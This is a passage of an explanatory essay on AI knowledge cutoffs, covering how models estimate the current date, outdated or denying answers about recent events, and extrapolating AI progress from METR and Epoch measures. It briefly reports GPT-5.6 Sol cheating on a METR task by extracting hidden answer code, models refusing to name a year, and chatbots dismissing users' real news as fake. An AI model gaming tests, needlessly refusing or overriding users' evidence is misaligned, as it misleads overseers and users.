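Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. The base versions of OLMo2 gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for 4% of prompts, a real but older answer for 81%, and a made-up answer for the rest. The fine-tuned versions declined to answer 54% of the prompts, and the answers they did give were closer to the cutoff.

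An earlier study, *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024), found a similar delay using 20,148 questions whose answers had changed several times since 2000. Meta's open model Llama 2 had a stated cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019. Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" to the question, along with a few examples, made the answers more recent. Fine-tuning on questions with answers from 2022 worked better, raising the score for that year by up to 62%, even with no date in the prompt. Llama 2 had evidently learned many of the newer facts but gave older ones by default.

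The question of which AI model is strongest has the same form as the Olympics question, but its answer changes far more often.

Stating the year can help a model choose the right fact. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the right answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. In four open models with seven to eight billion parameters, the year influenced the answer both by changing how the model represented the player and by acting directly on the choice of the next word. So a date can affect which fact a model recalls even if it hardly affects verb tense elsewhere.

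Niwa and colleagues kept only cases in which the model gave the right answer for at least two different years, so their results don't show how often stating a year produces the right answer. The facts also date from 2010 to 2020, well within the models' training data. If the stated year is after the cutoff, the model has no newer fact to select, so the date can at most indicate that the model's latest fact is probably out of date.

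All of this evidence comes from fairly small or old models. Today's leading commercial models may handle dates better, but outsiders often can't run the verb-tense test on them because they can't get the probabilities it requires.

### Working out a better date

Even a perfect score on these tests would not give a model today's date. OLMo2's answer of 2023 correctly describes its training data, but it was out of date for everyone who used the model from January 2024 onwards. A model without a date should start from the end of its knowledge and add the time that has probably passed since:

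today ≈ self-reported cutoff + correction + release lag + ½ × period of use

The correction is needed as reported cutoffs tend to be too early, partly because the training data contains little about the last months before the actual cutoff. The release lag is the time from the cutoff to the model's release. The last term is half the period of use because the average question comes at the midpoint if questions arrive evenly.

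As an illustration, take a correction of 3 months, a release lag of 6 months and a 12-month period of use:

3 + 6 + ½ × 12 = 15 months

The best single guess is then 15 months after the self-reported cutoff. If that cutoff is the end of June 2025, the guess is the end of September 2026.

Each input is uncertain, so the guess should be a range. Suppose the correction is between 0 and 6 months, the lag between 3 and 9, and the time since release between 0 and 12, with all values in each range equally likely and the three inputs independent. The total then lies between 3 and 27 months, with an 80% chance of falling between about 9 and 21. For the same model, that 80% range runs from about April 2026 to March 2027.

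The same assumptions give a probability for each calendar year:

| Year | Probability that it is the current year |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 1% |
| 2026 | 73% |
| 2027 | 26% |

Using the year the training data ends, 2025, as the current year would almost certainly be wrong here. The exact percentages depend on the invented inputs, but 2025 would remain a poor guess under any realistic release lag and period of use.

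Data that Pęzik and colleagues collected on models from 2025 and earlier allow a rough check of the 15-month figure. The second column below shows the cutoff each model gave when asked, and the last column shows its release date.

| Model | Self-reported cutoff | 15 months later | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | January 2025 | August 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | July 2024 | October 2025 | July 2025 |
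| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | July 2025 | May 2025 |
| Grok-4 | October 2023 | January 2025 | August 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | December 2022 | August 2025 |

For the first three models, the estimate falls two to five months after release, which is a reasonable guess for a model in use. For Grok-4 and GPT-OSS-120B, it falls before release, so it can't be right for any public user. It is still an improvement on the self-reported cutoffs, which fall 10 to 47 months before release.

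The 3-month correction is the weakest input. Pęzik and colleagues found developers' cutoff dates for 23 models, and the median model's self-reported cutoff was nine months too early. If newer models' self-reported cutoffs are too early by the same amount, the best guess for today's date would be 21 months after the self-reported cutoff.

A model can also check its self-reported cutoff against the events it can describe. If it reports a cutoff of June 2025 but can describe an AI release from November 2025 in detail, its training data must extend to at least November, and it should estimate the date from there. For example, GPT-OSS-120B's knowledge of the news lasted until about September 2023, two years past the cutoff it reported. Starting from the later date moves its estimate to December 2024, which is still eight months before the model's release, compared with 32 months for the original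 estimate.

If the system prompt includes the developer's stated cutoff, that date is a better starting point than either. The 3-month correction is then unnecessary, because it is meant to correct errors in the model's own report.

### Refusing to name a year

Some models make the opposite mistake and decline to give any date because they have no access to a clock or calendar. The estimate above needs neither. A user who asks "What year do you think it is?" already knows that the model can't be sure and is asking for its best guess.

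A model that refuses to estimate the date also has no basis for estimating how much AI has changed since its cutoff. An estimate such as "It is probably 15 months after my cutoff" implies that newer models are out and that benchmark scores have risen.

*AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models hold back when they should, doesn't demand a refusal for questions that may need newer information. Its grading rules also accept an approximate answer that comes with a disclaimer about the model's knowledge cutoff. A direct answer with no disclaimer fails. By that standard, a guess at the date is fine as long as the model presents it as a guess. Here is an invented example:

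> I can't see today's date, but my best guess is autumn 2026. My training data seems to end around June 2025, and people usually ask questions a year or more after that. If you tell me the date, I'll go by that.

The reader gets a date and the reason for it, and can correct the date in a few words. A model doesn't need to include either in replies where the date hardly matters.

Once the conversation contains a date, the model should use it instead of its estimate. A date from the system prompt, the user or a recent search result is normally better evidence than a calculation from uncertain averages. Gemini 2.5 should have taken the 2025 dates in its context as a sign that it was 2025, and a later Google model, Gemini 3, rejected the year even when its user stated it. A model should not reject a date just because it falls outside the estimated range, since people may use a model for much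 longer than 12 months.

A model sometimes receives two conflicting dates. *You can't eval GPT5 anymore* (2025), a post about running simulations with GPT-5, quotes the model's reasoning when the user gave the date as 10 August 2026 and the system date was 17 September 2025. The model decided that it could proceed but should point out the conflict and ask whether to simulate the later date. This is sensible when the date affects the task. If a model can't ask, the later date is usually safer for judging how old its knowledge of AI is, because underestimating that age can lead it to present an outdated result as the latest, while overestimating it may lead to an unnecessary search.

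## Recognising outdated answers about AI

An outdated answer about AI can be fluent, detailed and correct for an earlier date, so it often looks the same as a current one. But the errors tend to take a few recurring forms, most of which leave signs in the wording.

### Six common errors

The sample sentences in this table are invented, and all of them would be wrong in December 2026.

| Error | Sample sentence | Sign |
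|---|---|---|
| Presenting the newest model in the training data as the newest there is | "Anthropic's newest model is Claude Opus 4.5." | "Newest", "latest" or "best" with no date |
| Calling a largely solved benchmark unsolved | "SWE-bench Verified is far from solved, as the best systems fix only half of the bugs." | A score with no model name or date |
| Stating a past limit as a present one | "Current AI agents cannot complete freelance projects." | "Current systems cannot", with no system or test named |
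| Repeating an old forecast as today's | "Experts expect AI to pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam around 2028." | No date for the forecast, or a target that AI has already reached |
| Using an old model name in code | `model="gpt-4o"  # newest OpenAI model` | A model name the user didn't ask for |
| Denying an event or a model's existence | "There is no GPT-6 Astra. You probably mean GPT-5." | A flat denial, often with a theory about the user's mistake |

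None of these signs proves that an answer is wrong. The word "newest", for example, is fine if the model has just looked it up. A quick check is to find the most recent model or date the answer mentions. If an overview of AI agents from December 2026 mentions nothing later than Claude Opus 4.5, it probably describes the field as it was about a year earlier.

Claims about what AI "cannot" do need more care, because some of them stay true. A model without a search tool cannot report yesterday's news, however capable it is. The claim about freelance projects, by contrast, depends on how well particular systems did on a particular test. Claude Fable 5.2's large gain over its predecessor on the Remote Labor Index shows how quickly such a claim can become outdated. If an answer gives no reason for a limit, it's worth asking which system failed, on what test and when.

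If an answer reports a forecast without saying when it was made, a reader can't tell which results the forecaster had seen. A prediction from 2023 may still be interesting, but the experts who made it would predict something different now.

If code names an old model that its developer has shut down, the program stops with an error and somebody will notice. If the old model still runs, the program works, and its owner may use a weaker system for months without knowing. A coding assistant might also "correct" a newer model name that the user typed, because it looks like a misspelling of a name in its training data. Code written for an old version of a software library may likewise call functions that the current version no longer has. Comparing model names and library versions with the developers' current documentation catches most of these errors.

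### The denial of Maduro's capture

A well-documented case of the last error followed the US attack on Venezuela in the early hours of 3 January 2026, in which US forces captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 am New York time, the magazine Wired asked four chatbots why this had happened. Wired used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with the search service Perplexity, according to *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, a summary on the technology news site Slashdot.

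When asked about the invasion of Venezuela, ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes its explanation that the confusion could come from "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation". Perplexity also rejected the question and suggested misinformation as the source. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 answered correctly, and Gemini cited 15 sources, according to *ChatGPT zaprzeczał inwazji na Wenezuelę. Sztuczna inteligencja w chaosie* (2026), a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita.

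A knowledge cutoff alone can't explain these differences, because the event came after the cutoffs of all these models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly because it used its search tool. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) also reports that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly on 5 January by searching the web. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR attributes the different answers to the system's inconsistent decisions about when to search.

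Searching costs money and slows down answers, so these services don't do it for every question. A company spokesperson told Wired that Perplexity's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, this meant that the system used less computation on the answer. Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for systems with a cutoff. CJR considers them a product defect, because the companies advertise live search as the remedy for this problem. CJR's view seems fair, since two of the four services found the news that morning.

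Reports differ on how long the denials lasted. Marcus found ChatGPT's answer corrected a couple of hours later and suspected that OpenAI had intervened. In Spain, Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026) reported that the denials continued for most of the day, and that ChatGPT dismissed users' screenshots of the news as fakes. The Indian news site Republic World (2026) reported that ChatGPT was still treating the capture as speculation on 5 January, the day it answered CJR correctly. Differences in prompt wording, user account and ChatGPT version could all have contributed, so a single test of a chatbot is weak evidence of what another user will see.

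The denial was also poor reasoning, even for a model with no search tool. Training data that ends in 2024 contains no report of Maduro's capture whether or not it happened in 2026:

P(no report in the data | it happened) = P(no report in the data | it did not happen) = 1

The missing report is therefore no evidence either way. The model should instead consider how likely the event was beforehand and how strongly the user's question suggests that it happened:

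odds after the question = odds before × P(question | it happened) / P(question | it did not happen)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of such a capture were 1 to 1,000, and that people are 500 times as likely to ask why it happened if it did than if it didn't. Being asked the question then raises the odds to 1 to 2, a probability of about 33%. That is too low to accept the story without checking, but far too high to deny it.

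The release of a new AI model is much less surprising than the capture of a president. If the odds are 9 to 1 that a developer has released a successor since the cutoff, and a user is ten times as likely to mention a successor if it exists, then a user's mention of one raises the odds to 90 to 1, or about 99%. A model that denies that its developer's latest release exists is therefore making a worse mistake than ChatGPT made about Venezuela. A model that reviews papers or code can make the same mistake by marking a real system as fictitious.

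### Which Claude model is the newest?

In September 2026, a journalist asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini five questions about recent events and products for the Tom's Guide article *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*. By the article's scoring, ChatGPT answered all five correctly, Gemini four and Claude two. All three correctly identified the winner of that summer's World Cup and the major feature Apple had added to Siri.

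The only question that more than one chatbot got wrong was which flagship Claude model was the newest. ChatGPT named Claude Fable 5.1, released that month. Gemini named Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5, which were no longer the newest. Claude answered that Opus 5 was the newest flagship available to the public. It also listed Fable 5.1 among a more advanced group of models, but Tom's Guide marked the answer wrong because it didn't reflect that Fable 5.1 was readily available.

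The article identifies this chatbot only as "Claude 4.6". Both models with that number came out in February 2026, so their training data can't have included Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. The names must have come from a search or from the system prompt, so the model had fairly recent information but drew the wrong conclusion about which model was the public flagship. It seems more likely to have answered another question from memory, because it named the iPhone 17 as Apple's newest phone after the iPhone 18 Pro had been announced.

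In this informal test, the journalist reported one answer per question and didn't give the exact versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, so the scores are no basis for ranking the three products. But they show that a chatbot with search can answer questions about football correctly and still make mistakes about its own developer's models.

### Simulated experts with old information

Outdated knowledge is harder to notice when a prediction is based on it. *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (Bertolotti and Mari, 2025) used a language model to forecast the future of generative AI. A Delphi study normally asks a panel of human experts the same questions over several rounds and shows them a summary of the panel's answers between rounds. In this study, GPT-4o-mini played every expert, and the prompts gave each one a different nationality, education and professional background.

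Bertolotti and Mari ran 12 studies, each with five rounds and either 5 or 15 simulated experts. Geopolitical tension and international collaboration came up in all 12, and economic inequality in 11. The simulated responses also included proposals for an "AI Treaty", AI embassies and a marketplace for AI modules.

The studies took place in February 2025, but GPT-4o-mini's knowledge ended in October 2023. Bertolotti and Mari put the gap at 15 months and acknowledge that it is a substantial limitation in such a fast-moving field. The panel missed, for example, the step-by-step reasoning models that their introduction describes as the most effective on complex problems since GPT-4o came out in May 2024, seven months after the panel's knowledge ended. When the simulated experts discussed how AI might become better at reasoning, they suggested combining language models with symbolic logic, an older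 idea.

Adding more simulated experts wouldn't have helped, because they all ran on GPT-4o-mini and had the same cutoff. Their agreement mostly shows what that model tends to write, whereas agreement among 15 human experts would be some evidence that they were right, since they would have read and seen different things. The themes of international tension and inequality may still be relevant, but the technical predictions need checking against what was already true in February 2025.

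### Old data or a weak model

A wrong answer about current AI may come from old training data or from a lack of ability, and the remedy depends on the cause. A capable model with old data needs newer information, but a weak model may answer wrongly even when given the right article. The causes are hard to separate because newer models usually have both more recent data and greater ability.

*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, a study from NeurIPS 2025, tried to isolate the effect of knowledge cutoffs using medical advice that had changed. It compared the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of a US guideline for treating COVID-19 and turned the differences into 363 multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, whose cutoffs came before the newer guideline, did significantly worse than models with later cutoffs. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B all scored above 90%.

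The study concludes that the age of the training data, not just model size, made the difference. But the two models with old data also belong to an earlier generation and are weaker in general. GPT-5 would probably beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on most medical questions, including those whose answers hadn't changed. Unchanged recommendations would make a good control. If the older models did nearly as well as GPT-5 on those, the case for data age would be much stronger.

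*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) made a better comparison by testing the same model on older and newer material. The test uses 30 neuroscience papers. A model sees a paper's general topic, proposes a narrower question and designs an experiment. The test software then steers it towards a study from the paper and shows it the result. After several of these steps, the model writes its conclusions, and another model compares them with the paper's own. Each of the paper's conclusions earns 1 point if the model fully recovers it, 0.6 if it partly recovers it and 0 otherwise. That score is multiplied by the share of the supporting results that the model had seen.

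All five models except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after their cutoffs. Since a model's general ability is the same on both sets of papers, the drop suggests that it benefited from having the older papers, or discussions of them, in its training data. The newer papers might also have been harder, although the models' cutoffs differ, so the papers were divided at different dates.

This table gives each model's cutoff, as Cui lists it, and its average conclusion score on all 30 papers, with GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting.

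| Model | Cutoff used in the study | Conclusion score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 0.295 |
| o3 | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | July 2024 | 0.201 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 0.164 |

The model with the oldest data, o3, came second, one place ahead of the model with the most recent data. Recent data helps a given model, but a more capable model with older data can still do better at research tasks.

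Thirty papers from one field are a small sample, and some of the cutoffs are uncertain. The September 2025 cutoff used for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is its release month, but Anthropic says its training data ends in July 2025. Any paper published between those dates would have counted as one the model could have seen. Cui interprets the drop as a sign that models struggle with truly new science, but also says that missing facts could explain it. Either explanation is a reason to be more careful when asking a model about recent AI research.

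### Do models always underestimate AI?

Because AI has been improving, old information about it usually makes the field look weaker than it is. But it can also overstate progress or what is available. An old forecast may have been too optimistic, and a model may recommend a product that its developer has since withdrawn, for example by telling someone in December 2026 to select GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

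Models also tend to overestimate their own chances of completing a task. This may seem surprising, since their training data mostly describes weaker systems. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks before attempting it. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

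In a second experiment, a model could accept or decline nine programming jobs, one after another. It earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. Barkan and colleagues chose jobs that the model had a 50% chance of succeeding at, and told it the result of each job it accepted. After eight jobs, all the models still predicted success more than half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline about half the jobs and began to make a profit, while GPT-4.1 continued to accept too many and roughly broke even.

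In a third experiment, which used longer programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models did not reason step by step in the first two experiments. Later models are also overconfident, at least on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. According to *Blind Spots* (2026), GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of such tasks, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set, they overestimated by 15 and 41 points.

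So the same model can underestimate the field and overestimate itself. Imagine that the best AI systems can fix 80% of the bugs in some collection, and that the model answering the question can fix 60%. Asked about AI in general, it says that current systems fix about half. Asked to fix one of these bugs, it says it is 90% sure it will succeed. It is 30 points too low about the field and 30 points too high about itself. (The numbers are invented.)

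A model's tendency to overrate its own work probably has little to do with its cutoff, and newer information about AI might not correct it. Readers also shouldn't correct for outdated knowledge by assuming that AI is better than the model claims, because that would make its estimates of its own work even less accurate. They can best check claims about the field against published results, but they need to test the model's work to check its claims about that work.

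### What search has and hasn't fixed

Outdated answers are arguably a shrinking problem, now that most assistants can search the web. ChatGPT did well in the Tom's Guide test, and two of the four services in Wired's test found news that was only hours old. Search doesn't help if a model treats real results as fiction, as Gemini 3 did, but simple questions about recent events now often get correct answers.

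The harder case is a request that depends on a recent change without mentioning it. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested eight models with search on facts about people who had recently died or left office. They wrote a direct question and an indirect request for each fact. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died on 5 March 2026. The direct question was whether he was alive, and the indirect request was for veteran British computer scientists who could be invited to write a foreword to a new book. An answer to the indirect request was wrong if it recommended Hoare.

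These are the results for deaths, using each company's own search tool. "Effort" is a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

| Model | Direct, low effort | Indirect, low effort | Direct, high effort | Indirect, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.0% | 58.5% | 96.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 57.5% | 100.0% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 87.5% |

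All three models could find out that somebody had died, but at low effort they missed the death in more than 40% of the indirect requests, usually because they didn't search. Phukan and colleagues also ran the models with a shared search tool and a system prompt that gave the date, the model's cutoff and an instruction to search before answering questions that might depend on recent events. Opus 4.7 still ran no searches on 68% of the indirect requests about deaths at low effort, and on 23% at high effort. When it searched at least twice, it was right almost 80% of the time.

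These percentages overstate how often ordinary requests go wrong. Phukan and colleagues kept only requests for which the model, with search turned off, had recommended the affected person all three times, so it would almost certainly answer them wrongly unless it searched. The benchmark also contains no questions about AI.

The gap was usually smaller for people who had left office than for people who had died. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to check facts that change routinely. That should help with questions like "What is the best AI model?", because the answer obviously changes. It may help less when someone asks for a five-year staffing plan, a school's homework policy or a program that calls a language model. A good response depends on what AI can do now, but the person hasn't asked about that, so the model may answer from memory without checking.

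A user can ask directly about a hidden assumption. If a staffing plan depends on AI being unable to handle customer complaints, the user can ask, "Which AI systems handle customer complaints today, and how well did they do in the most recent tests?"

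## Estimating how far AI has moved since the cutoff

Once a model has estimated today's date, it can also estimate how much AI has changed since its cutoff. It needs a result it knows, the rate at which similar results have been improving, and the time since that result. The estimate will be rough, but it is usually closer to the truth than assuming that nothing has changed.

For a quantity that doubles every T months, the growth over L months is

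growth factor = 2^(L/T)

If something doubles every six months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/6), or four, in a year. Some measures rise by a fairly constant number of points instead, and for those

new value = old value + points per year × L/12

L is measured from the date of the known result, which may be earlier than the cutoff. Suppose a model's training data ends in August 2025, and the latest score in that data for some test is from March 2025. By September 2026, the gap since the cutoff is 13 months, but the score is 18 months old.

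Finding a suitable rate is harder than doing the arithmetic. The rate should come from many systems over several years, on a measure that still has room to rise. Few single benchmarks qualify, because the best systems can go from a very low score to a nearly perfect one in little over a year. The time horizon published by the nonprofit METR and the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI are broader measures and work better.

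### How METR measures the time horizon

The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. "Length" here means the time a skilled person needs, however long the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and that a program can score them automatically. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results. The curve has this form:

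P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and k determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. For a task of length h, t/h is 1 and the probability is 50%.

A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do half of all two-hour jobs. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people who set the times were also new to each task, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Somebody who already knows the project may need much less time.

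### Four times or seventeen times in a year

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced this measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the pace may have increased to a doubling every four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and calculated the rates again. The choice of rate makes a large difference over a 12-month gap:

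| Doubling time | Data behind it | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Models since 2019, with old estimates for those before 2023 | 3.6 times |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, new task set | 6.9 times |
| About 4 months | Possible rate for 2024, old task set | 8 times |
| 109 days | Models since 2024, old task set | 10 times |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, new task set | 17 times |

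The 196-day figure covers the longest period, but that period includes years of slower progress. The 89-day figure is more recent, but it is based on few models. The 89-day figure also depends on the choice of tasks, since the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old set. Switching to the new set lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. This made the line between them steeper, although the models were the same.

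Later measurements can't easily settle which rate is right. METR's January table gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes. Starting from GPT-5, the 196-day rate predicts that the best model six months later, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, would have a horizon of 6.8 hours. The four-month rate predicts 10 hours, and the 89-day rate 14.8 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, which seems to favour the faster rates, but its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*), a range that includes all three predictions.

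Four months is a sensible rate to start from because it lies between the extremes. It is better to calculate with a slower and a faster rate too, since the spread between the results shows how uncertain the estimate is.

### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

To find a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and others it usually can't. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR measured human times for five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of where its success rate would drop. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

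Cheating makes the readings even less certain. METR (2026) found a higher cheating rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon therefore depends heavily on how METR treats such attempts.

Extrapolations now pass this limit quickly. Suppose the latest value in a model's training data is GPT-5's 214 minutes, and a user asks about time horizons in December 2026, 16 months later. Doubling every 196 days gives about 20 hours, doubling every four months gives 57 hours, and doubling every 89 days gives 160 hours. All three are in the range where METR doesn't trust Time Horizon 1.1, so it can't show which is closest.

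METR has since added tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original set, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. A current horizon should come from METR's update, because changing the tasks can shift the whole series, as it did in January.

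### Epoch's index of many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of nearly 40 benchmarks into one score. It can keep rising after models reach the top of any single benchmark, which makes it more useful than a single benchmark over long gaps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, both without a margin of error, probably because Epoch uses them to fix the scale.

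Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason step by step before they answer. Its earlier analysis put the rate at about 15 points a year since April 2024 and about 8 before that. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. The three recent rates agree much more closely than METR's doubling times do.

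A year of progress at the current rate is about as large as the difference between GPT-4o and o1, one of those first reasoning models. GPT-4o scored 128.8 on the index in May 2024, and o1 scored 142.7 that December.

The index also allows a test of the whole method. Imagine a model whose data ends in August 2025, just after the release of GPT-5. The best score had risen from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150.0, a rate of 14.8 points a year. Ten months later, that rate predicts

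150 + 14.8 × 10/12 ≈ 162.3

In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The match is partly luck. Starting the line at o1 instead gives 11.5 points a year and a prediction of 159.6, and Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8. Epoch also recalculates old scores when it adds data, so a model might have learned slightly different numbers. Even so, either prediction is far better than assuming the best score is still 150.

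Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months. This gives some support to the four-month rate, although the two measures are based on many of the same models and so share some weaknesses.

The rate itself can also change, and METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

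### FrontierMath Tier 4, from 5% to 97.6%

The method gives much worse results for the score on a single test. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's set of extremely hard mathematics problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Suppose that in September 2026 somebody asks a model with training data to August 2025 for the best score. The score in its training data is 14 months old.

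To project a test score forward, it is better to multiply the odds (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) than the percentage, which can't exceed 100%. A score of 5% means odds of 5 to 95. If the odds grow by a factor of 11.3, they become about 57 to 95, which is a score of 37%. The odds on a mathematics test may not grow as fast as METR's time horizon, but a single known score isn't enough to calculate a growth rate, so the model has to use a rate from another measure.

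| Doubling time | Growth in 14 months | If the percentage doubles | If the odds double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 4.5 times | 22% | 19% |
| 4 months | 11.3 times | 57% | 37% |
| 89 days | 28 times | 140% | 60% |

The actual best score was 97.6%, from GPT-6 Astra, as the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in September 2026. Even at the fastest rate, extrapolating the odds gives an estimate almost 38 percentage points too low. For the score to rise from 5% to 97.6%, the odds had to grow by a factor of about 770, doubling about every six weeks.

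Epoch also released a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026, after finding errors that affected 42% of all its problems. The corrected Tier 4 had 43 problems instead of 50. A correct solution can be marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, so the original 5% may have been too low. The two scores are therefore not strictly comparable, though the corrections seem unlikely to explain most of a rise of more than 90 points.

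GPT-6 Astra then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to tell the best systems apart. After that, AI could improve a great deal without any change in the score.

### ARC-AGI-3, a test whose full version came after the cutoff

A model can't extrapolate from results that are missing from its training data. ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, measures how efficiently AI systems learn new skills in unfamiliar, abstract environments. ARC Prize released a public preview with playable games in July 2025 and the full test in March 2026. Training data that ends in January 2026 may therefore mention the test, but it can't include any scores on the full version. It may include scores on the earlier ARC-AGI tests, but those can't substitute for ARC-AGI-3 scores because the tasks are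 different.

The best score at launch was 0.50%, in ARC Prize's revised figures. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in early September. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains why many headlines gave Astra 99.9% instead. Astra got that score with a "Provider Adapter" harness (the software that connects a model to a test), which rival developers had no access to. The 62.7% came from ARC Prize's neutral Standard harness, so it is the better figure for comparing different developers' models.

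In September 2026, a model with an April 2026 cutoff might have given a worse answer about ARC-AGI-3 than a model with a January cutoff. The older model could only have answered that it had no scores for the full test. The newer one might have answered that the best AI systems score below 1%, which was true in April but badly wrong by September.

Past scores would not have helped it much either. Erdil argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but poorly for tasks it can't do at all. If every system scores close to zero, a straight line through the scores can put success decades away. His example is a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which doesn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. By 2025, these had become some of the main uses of AI.

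A model can still roughly estimate progress on a benchmark without knowing any scores. Developers usually want a new benchmark to be hard for existing systems, so the first scores tend to be low. If the benchmark has been out for several months, the best score has probably risen, perhaps by a lot.

### Progress in one field and delay in another

A rate of progress measured on one kind of work may not apply to another. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, but the horizons differ greatly, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Its November update also included work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models more easily on work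 that a program can check, such as code and mathematics, so a rate measured on such work is likely to be too high for tasks without a clear right answer.

Even within one company, progress can be uneven. According to iXBT, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor model training but only 25% of requests to write code for running models.

Naam makes the strongest case against applying benchmark trends to ordinary work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI to calculate how long a task can be before the success rate falls below 80%. The limit is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates from the index and METR's trend are 41 and 33 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than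 those trends would predict.

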